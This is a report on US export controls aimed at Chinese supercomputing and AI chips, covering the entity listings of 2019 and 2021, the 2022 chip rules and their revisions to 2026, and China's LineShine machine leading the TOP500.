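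Three days after the listing, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of the deal. It quoted Robert Spalding, a retired Air Force general and former National Security Council official, who accused AMD of handing over "the keys to the kingdom". The Journal also reported that Pentagon officials had tried to get AMD to submit the venture to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign deals on security grounds. AMD reportedly refused, arguing that the committee had no jurisdiction over joint ventures.

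AMD replied that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments starting in 2015, that no agency had objected, and that the Commerce Department had told it beforehand that the technology was not restricted. It added that better processors were already on sale and that it had put protections in place against reverse engineering. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* prints the reply in full. *AMD Denies Improperly Giving Sensitive Chip Technology to China* (Pressman, 2019) reports that the Journal stood by its story.

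Both accounts could be true. AMD could have followed every rule and still given a supplier of the Chinese military something valuable, because the rules depended mainly on how powerful the technology was. By 2019 the same department had changed its view of the customer.

The value of the technology is also disputed. TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019), by a chip industry insider, argued in response that Chinese companies had passed off imports as a domestic breakthrough and that the Journal had believed the hype. By this account, the deal did little to reduce China's dependence on American chips. The production chain supports that view, since Hygon could not change its own processor without AMD's approval or have it made without an American factory.

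After the listing, AMD could no longer help with the design and HMC could no longer order from GlobalFoundries, which left the venture, in Cutress and Wilson's words, "in limbo if not defunct". Higon's companies kept the design they had already licensed. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had confirmed about three weeks earlier that they would not get a newer one, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019). So the main immediate loss was manufacturing. AMD lost fairly little, as it had booked about $200 million of the $293 million licence fee by March 2019. It booked nothing more in the rest of the year.

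### Seven more names in April 2021

BIS listed seven more Chinese organisations on 8 April 2021. Three were the chip designers Phytium, in Tianjin, the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, and Sunway Microelectronics. The last two were connected with the ShenWei processors in the Sunway machines. The other four were the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The Wuxi centre houses TaihuLight, which had taken first place almost five years earlier.

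The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) states that the seven had bought American goods for activities supporting China's military, its "destabilizing military modernization efforts, and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes. It does not specify which organisation had done what, or name a machine. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave a plainer reason, which would make anyone building a fast enough computer in China a military concern. In a statement quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), she called supercomputing vital for "perhaps almost all" modern weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones.

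| | February 2015 | June 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | NUDT and three supercomputing centres | Sugon, three chip affiliates and the Jiangnan Institute | Three chip designers and four supercomputing centres |
| Main ground | Nuclear weapons work on machines with US chips | Military customers, army ownership and links to Sugon | Support for the military, its modernisation or weapons programmes |
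| Licence policy | Case by case | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Phytium was the most vulnerable because it relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the processors it designed. TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from Phytium within days.

The rule may not have required this. A chip made in Taiwan to a Chinese design would not normally fall under US export jurisdiction unless enough of its content was American, and Cutress and Wilson put that threshold at 25%. But TSMC depended on American equipment and customers, and Washington had just used a special rule to cut off its sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, so it had reason to be cautious. BIS gave itself much firmer authority over such chips in October 2022.

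### China leaves the rankings

China stopped submitting its best machines to the TOP500, though sources disagree on when. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts the change at around 2021, after the US had blacklisted Sugon and the Wuxi centre, while Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* dates the last Chinese HPL submission to 2019. In mid-2023 the highest-ranked Chinese machines on the list were still TaihuLight, in seventh place, and Tianhe-2A, in tenth.

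The usual explanation comes from Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the list and knows many of the Chinese researchers. He has long reported that they told him they were not permitted to submit results. He says the motive was to avoid American attention, but this is partly his own inference. He speculated in an interview with Ling, *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, that if China had the world's top computer, the United States might restrict more technology. That fear would have been reasonable after 2019, when BIS described its new targets as the leaders of China's exascale effort. Still, the account is second-hand and relies on unnamed researchers, and the timing is consistent with it but does not prove it.

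If China wanted to keep its new machines secret, it made only a half-hearted effort. Its teams kept entering the Gordon Bell Prize with papers describing research programs that ran on the machines. The Next Platform observed that the papers earned the teams technical credit without disclosing a full specification or an HPL score. The teams could also choose the programs that showed the machines at their best.

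### What is known of OceanLight and Tianhe-3

OceanLight is TaihuLight's successor at Wuxi, and the papers leave no real doubt that it exists and is very large. The team that won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize used it to simulate Sycamore, a Google quantum processor. Google had estimated in 2019 that a conventional supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a task that Sycamore had done in minutes, and the Chinese team cut this to 304 seconds. Its program had a measured speed of 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which is not comparable to a TOP500 result because HPL requires 64-bit arithmetic.

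OceanLight again had a finalist in 2023, a simulation of the volcanic eruption near Tonga. According to BestHub, it followed 400 billion particles on 39 million cores with 80% efficiency. That figure probably describes how well the program kept its speed as it spread over more cores, rather than its share of the machine's peak speed, since TaihuLight's best finalist in 2016 reached only about a third of peak.

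The HPL figures have much weaker support. TechRadar's *China may be secretly sitting on the two most powerful supercomputers* relays a report, based on one unnamed source, that OceanLight recorded "a peak score" of 1.3 exaflop/s on the benchmark in March 2021. This wording does not clearly distinguish peak performance from an HPL result, which for TaihuLight was only about three-quarters of peak. By September 2023, The Next Platform's *Oceanlite* gave 1.5 exaflop/s as its headline figure.

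Tianhe-3, built by NUDT, also appeared in Gordon Bell papers. The 2021 report put its score almost level with OceanLight's. Later rumours, collected by Notebookcheck, gave it a peak of 2.05 exaflop/s and an HPL result of 1.57 exaflop/s, but nobody outside China has been able to check these figures. If they are right, Tianhe-3 would have reached 77% of its peak, against 61% for Tianhe-2A. That is possible with a new chip, and Tianhe-3's Matrix-3000 combines general-purpose cores and accelerators in one design.

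Dongarra has also spoken of a third exascale machine, which is for now the least certain of the three. It would presumably be Sugon's, which observers had long thought American sanctions had stopped. Notebookcheck mentions talk of a two-exaflop/s system built on Hygon processors. If it exists, Hygon found another way to get chips made after losing GlobalFoundries, and the 2019 listing only delayed Sugon.

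### The American machines arrive

Summit stayed in first place for two years, and tuning raised its HPL result to 148.6 petaflop/s. Japan's Fugaku took the lead in June 2020, so neither the United States nor China held the official record when the first exascale runs reportedly took place in China.

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, became the first machine to pass an exaflop/s on the TOP500 in June 2022. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, replaced it at the top of the list in November 2024 and serves the nuclear weapons programme. Both use AMD processors and accelerators. The Energy Department had planned for Aurora, an Intel machine, to be the first, in 2021, but it passed an exaflop/s only in 2024. The table compares the published results with the Chinese estimates, using the latest American figures from TOP500 and Tom's Hardware.

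| Machine | HPL, exaflop/s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OceanLight (China) | about 1.3 | Unnamed source, 2021 |
| Tianhe-3 (China) | 1.57 | Rumour |
| Frontier (US) | 1.102 in June 2022, 1.353 in June 2026 | Published result |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.742 in November 2024, 1.809 in June 2026 | Published result |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | Published result |

If the report about OceanLight is right, China reached exascale about a year before the United States. The US government still delivered a capable exascale machine by the mid-2020s, as it had promised in its 2016 plan.

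The NSCI's target, a hundredfold gain over 10-petaflop systems on real applications, was harder to meet than a target score on HPL. The Energy Department assigned much of the work to its Exascale Computing Project, which cost about $1.8 billion over seven years, excluding the machines. The project paid for scientific programs, the software beneath them and hardware research by American vendors, including $258 million in contracts that the department announced in June 2017. It restated the target as an equivalent one, 50 times the performance of machines like the 20-petaflop Titan. The project met its own goal of bringing at least half of a selected group of applications past the fiftyfold mark. Some of that gain came from better algorithms, so it overstates what the hardware alone delivered.

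The HPCG benchmark provides a check independent of the project's own scoring. Frontier reached 14.05 petaflop/s on it in November 2022. That is about 140 times the 2014 score of Mira, the American 10-petaflop machine, but only 33 times that of Japan's K computer, which had a similar peak and far better access to memory. On this kind of work, Frontier therefore met Obama's target when compared with Mira but not when compared with K. Mira is probably the fairer comparison, because the United States had been using Mira and machines like it.

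### What became of the NSCI

The initiative faded before most of these machines were running. The government asked for public comments on the initiative's objectives in June 2019 and published an update that November, subtitled "Pioneering the Future of Computing". A year later the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates research across agencies, issued a new strategic plan for the "future advanced computing ecosystem". The plan's title did not mention the NSCI, and the plan covered cloud services, data networks and new kinds of processor as well as the largest supercomputers.

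The government's NITRD page, *National Strategic Computing Initiative (NSCI)*, lists no event later than a November 2021 conference session named after the 2020 plan. There was little to shut down, because the money had always come through the agencies' own budgets. The Energy Department kept its exascale funding and put El Capitan into service in 2024.

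## From supercomputer blacklists to AI chip controls, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, four months after Frontier took the lead in the TOP500, BIS issued a much broader set of controls. BIS's earlier listings had restricted sales to named Chinese organisations. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of the most powerful chips to every buyer in China. Much of the rule concerns supercomputers, although it is now best known as the start of American controls on AI chips. BIS cited both China's progress towards exascale machines and its ambitions in AI as reasons for the rule.

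### The chip limits and the supercomputer control

The new limits applied to chips that met two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, also had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second meets the second condition exactly, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. The first condition matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and those chips must constantly share results.

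Nvidia's new flagship AI chip, the H100, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,800, and its links run at 900 gigabytes per second. In FP64, the format used for traditional simulation, it reaches at most 67 teraflop/s, for a score of only about 4,300. Its score therefore crossed the threshold only because of its speed at AI arithmetic. Exporters now needed a licence to ship one to China, and BIS applied a presumption of denial.

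Under the supercomputer control, a seller who knows that a chip or computer will go into a supercomputer in China needs a licence, even if the chip is far below the limits. The control covers ordinary server processors and other chips that perform as few as 8 trillion operations per second. It has no exceptions, even for replacement parts that would normally qualify for one. BIS expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year from the chip limits but only five from the supercomputer control, presumably because it had already listed most of the Chinese organisations that build such machines.

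### The 28 organisations

BIS also applied a foreign direct product rule to 28 organisations already on the Entity List. This type of rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

The 2022 rule applies, for example, to Phytium, the Tianjin chip designer that relied on a Taiwanese factory. A chip that Phytium orders from Taiwan falls under US jurisdiction if the factory depends on equipment derived from certain American technology and knows that Phytium is involved. The factory then needs an American licence, which BIS will normally refuse. BIS explained that conventional controls would not stop many supercomputer parts based on American technology because they are made outside the United States.

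The table groups the 28 by the date and origin of their listings.

| Origin of the listing | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015, supercomputing | 4 | NUDT and the Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin centres |
| June 2019, supercomputing | 5 | Sugon, its three chip affiliates and the Jiangnan Institute |
| April 2021, supercomputing | 7 | Three chip designers and the Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou centres |
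| 2019 and 2020, surveillance | 6 | SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek, Dahua and Intellifusion |
| Other listings | 6 | Three universities, two chip companies and a state aerospace institute |

Sixteen of the 28 therefore came from the supercomputing listings, including every organisation those listings had added. BIS said all 28 were added between 2015 and 2021, but its own entries date one university's listing to 2001 and the aerospace institute's to August 2022.

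The rule also ended case-by-case review for the three supercomputing centres listed in 2015. Their 2022 entries have a presumption of denial and cite only the 2015 rule and the new one, so BIS must have tightened the terms in October 2022.

### What counts as a supercomputer

To enforce its control on supercomputers, BIS legally defined one as a system with a combined theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). BIS gave the example of racks six and a half feet tall on 6,400 square feet of floor, and the space may include the empty aisles between them. The volume limit presumably keeps computers scattered across a company's offices from counting as one machine.

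Tianhe-2, the machine behind the 2015 listings, would not have qualified. Its peak was 54.90 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 32-bit, a little over half of each threshold. The upgraded Tianhe-2A, at 100.68 petaflop/s, exceeds the 64-bit threshold by less than 1%, and qualifies only if almost the whole machine fits within the permitted volume.

TaihuLight passes by a wider margin, with a peak of 125.4 petaflop/s. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives TaihuLight's floor area as 605 square metres, or about 6,500 square feet, slightly more than the area in BIS's illustration. But the part of the machine that fits in BIS's area would still peak at more than 120 petaflop/s.

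Surprisingly few AI chips are needed to meet the same test. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 teraflop/s in FP64 when it uses its matrix units, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and at about 34 without them. Reaching 100 petaflop/s takes about 1,500 chips at the higher rate and about 2,900 at the lower one. Meeting the 32-bit threshold takes about 3,000. The right count is probably 1,500, because the definition refers to maximum theoretical capacity. That many H100s would fit in fewer than 190 standard eight-chip servers, a small cluster for a leading AI company.

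Sellers already needed a licence for every H100, so the supercomputer definition matters more for weaker chips. After the rule came out, Nvidia made the A800 for China, with links slow enough to avoid the chip limits. About 5,100 of them together would still meet the definition, and a seller who knew they were meant for such a system would have needed a licence. The knowledge requirement weakens the rule, however, because a dealer who ships a few hundred chips may not know how many the buyer already has.

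### Did the blacklists prefigure the AI controls?

The supercomputer listings prefigured the 2022 rule in its targets and its reasoning, but not in its most important measure.

BIS made nearly the same military argument as before. It repeated its 2015 charge that the Tianhe machines were used for nuclear weapons work, and again argued that fast computers improve the design of nuclear weapons and missiles. It added newer concerns about AI, including its use in military decision-making, autonomous systems and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Under the supercomputer control, BIS still judged a sale by what the machine would do.

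The procedure was also similar. In August 2014, the Commerce Department privately told Intel that it needed licences for certain Chinese projects, six months before the department listed NUDT. In late August 2022, the department sent notices to Nvidia and AMD limiting their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), and the general rule followed within weeks.

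The chip limits applied to all of China, not only to blacklisted organisations. After October 2022, Nvidia needed a licence to sell an H100 to any customer there, including a hospital. BIS gave part of the reason when it explained a related restriction on Americans who help Chinese chip factories. It said China was deliberately merging its civilian and military industries, which made it harder for sellers to tell which goods would have a military use. NUDT had already shown that a buyer could get around a blacklist by using an alias.

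BIS also restricted equipment for making advanced chips in China. None of the supercomputer listings had applied such a restriction to the whole country. The equipment controls could matter more in the long run, because a country that cannot buy fast chips will try to make them.

Some of the 2022 rule came from export limits based on computer speed, which are much older than the listings. From 1996, sellers generally needed a licence to send China a computer that could perform more than 2 billion theoretical operations per second for a military user, or 7 billion for a civilian one. The 2022 rule still includes later versions of those limits, measured in weighted teraflops. Its country-wide performance limit was partly a return to this older method, which BIS now applied to individual chips and set with AI arithmetic in mind.

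The foreign direct product rule for the 28 organisations followed the one that BIS had used against Huawei in 2020. BIS added a new footnote to the Entity List beside the one that marks Huawei and its affiliates. BIS had listed the six surveillance companies over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, a reason unrelated to supercomputers. Someone who had read only the supercomputer listings in 2021 would reasonably have predicted more names on the list, but probably not a limit on chips for all of China.

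### The controls since 2022

BIS dropped the condition on links in 2023, which put chips like the A800 under control. The main threshold is still 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), with lower thresholds for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, a requirement BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS put the requirement in the section of its regulations it had created for supercomputers.

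Alongside the chip limits, BIS continued its older practice of listing organisations. In March 2025 it added 80 from several countries, and one of its stated aims was to restrict China's ability to acquire and develop exascale computers for military use. BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) attributes 12 of the additions, 11 in China and one in Taiwan, to work on advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users close to China's military industry.

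In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, qualifies for this review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions sellers must meet, which include enough supply for American customers, independent testing in the United States and checks on who will use the chips, even remotely. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in most other countries, so a Chinese company may now find it easier to get H200s approved for use in Shenzhen than in Singapore.

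Chinese companies could also rent the chips. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule, effective on the 19th, on data centres that serve them remotely. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites, and those already above it have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded many American-owned users.

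Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s, roughly half the number that counts as a supercomputer under the 2022 definition. The newer threshold is therefore stricter, and it is based on the arithmetic that AI companies use most. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

### LineShine

By then, China had returned to first place on the TOP500. LineShine led the June 2026 list with 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and remained first in November.

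LineShine is at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, which BIS listed in April 2021 and included among the 28 organisations in 2022. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) reports that LineShine's chief designer, Yutong Lu, also directs the centre. Lu was the system designer of Tianhe-2 when the United States cut off its Intel chips. Dongarra says the machine's hardware development began in 2023, so the whole project took place under the tighter controls.

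LineShine has 22,680 nodes, each with two LX2 processors and no separate accelerators. An LX2 has 304 cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second and peaks at 60.3 teraflop/s in FP64, or 128 operations per core per cycle, compared with eight for TaihuLight's computing cores. The difference comes largely from a matrix unit in every core, which does the kind of work that other machines do on GPUs.

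| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| HPL, exaflop/s | 2.198 | 1.809 |
| Power, megawatts | 42.2 | about 29.7 |
| HPCG, petaflop/s | 22.00 | 17.41 |
| HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | 7.92 | 16.7 |

LineShine is about 22% faster than El Capitan on HPL but uses about 42% more power. It also leads on HPCG, the benchmark that exposed TaihuLight's slow memory. The 32 gigabytes of very fast memory inside each processor package helped LineShine reach 0.8% of its peak on that test, compared with 0.3% for TaihuLight.

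Fourteen teams used the machine for Gordon Bell submissions in 2026, and six became finalists for the main prize or its climate counterpart. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated network with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion connections. The program ran at 24.44 petaflop/s, only about 1.1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used, because simulated neurons mostly exchange small, irregular messages.

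### What LineShine says about self-sufficiency

LineShine is strong evidence that China can design a leading supercomputer without American processors. Its LX2 processor, network and operating system are all Chinese, although the LX2 uses an instruction set from the British company Arm. The LX2's 8-bit speed gives it a TPP of about 7,700, which is well over the 4,800 threshold in US export controls but only about half the score of the H200, which BIS may now let Nvidia sell to China.

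The evidence on manufacturing is much weaker. Dongarra writes that the LX2's manufacturer and production process are "not stated". If a Chinese factory made the roughly 45,000 processors in LineShine, American limits on chipmaking equipment did not prevent production on that scale. If a foreign factory made them with American equipment, it would normally have needed a licence that BIS was very unlikely to grant. The same question applies to the fast memory, which BIS now also controls and whose supplier Dongarra does not identify.

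Huawei may have been involved. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) lists a mathematics library called KML among the software used on LineShine, and Huawei has a library of that name for its own Arm processors. This is weak evidence about who designed the chip, and it gives no indication of who manufactured it.

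### Why first place does not mean a lead in AI

LineShine came only fourth on HPL-MxP, a benchmark closer to AI work. The task is the same as in HPL, but computers can use a method that the HPL rules forbid. They find a rough solution in 16-bit or other low-precision arithmetic, then correct it in repeated steps until it is as accurate as an FP64 answer. Machines with fast low-precision arithmetic benefit most from this method.

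El Capitan ran 9.2 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, while LineShine ran only 3.6 times as fast. TOP500 attributes LineShine's modest gain to its lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. The LX2's 16-bit peak is only four times its FP64 peak, so LineShine came close to the largest gain its hardware allows. An H100's 16-bit peak is about 15 times its FP64 peak.

LineShine has a peak of about 10.9 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly as much as 11,000 H100s. AI companies have built far larger systems, and most do not submit them to the TOP500. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, who judged that xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Colossus had about 200,000 AI chips in March 2025. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, told Reuters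 that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies took part. His claim is plausible even in the 64-bit arithmetic that HPL uses, because 200,000 H100s would have an FP64 peak of about 13 exaflop/s, nearly five times LineShine's.

Pilz and colleagues also estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset, and China about 15%. These shares are rough, because the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips and is now well out of date. But a fivefold gap is large, and LineShine is too small to have changed it much.

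The number of systems a country has on the TOP500 is not a reliable measure of its computing power. China had 18 systems on the November 2026 list and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China had 41 in 2010, when it first took the top spot, and it has not lost computing power since then.

At least one very large Chinese machine is missing from the list. Zhou and colleagues ran their AI program on both LineShine and a system they call the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). CNIS has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, and each accelerator peaks at 32.7 teraflop/s in FP64, for a total of about 1.47 exaflop/s. An HPL result of only 30% of that peak would have put CNIS in the top ten, but according to TOP500 (2026), China reported no large system other than LineShine in November.

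CNIS may be the third Chinese exascale machine that Dongarra had mentioned, which observers linked to Sugon. The paper does not name the chipmakers, but it describes x86 processors and accelerators that run software compatible with AMD's, which would fit Sugon's affiliate Hygon. The program needed 32-bit arithmetic and ran at 1.2 exaflop/s on LineShine and 1.0 on CNIS. But in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, CNIS has a peak of about 21 exaflop/s, nearly twice that of the first-place machine.
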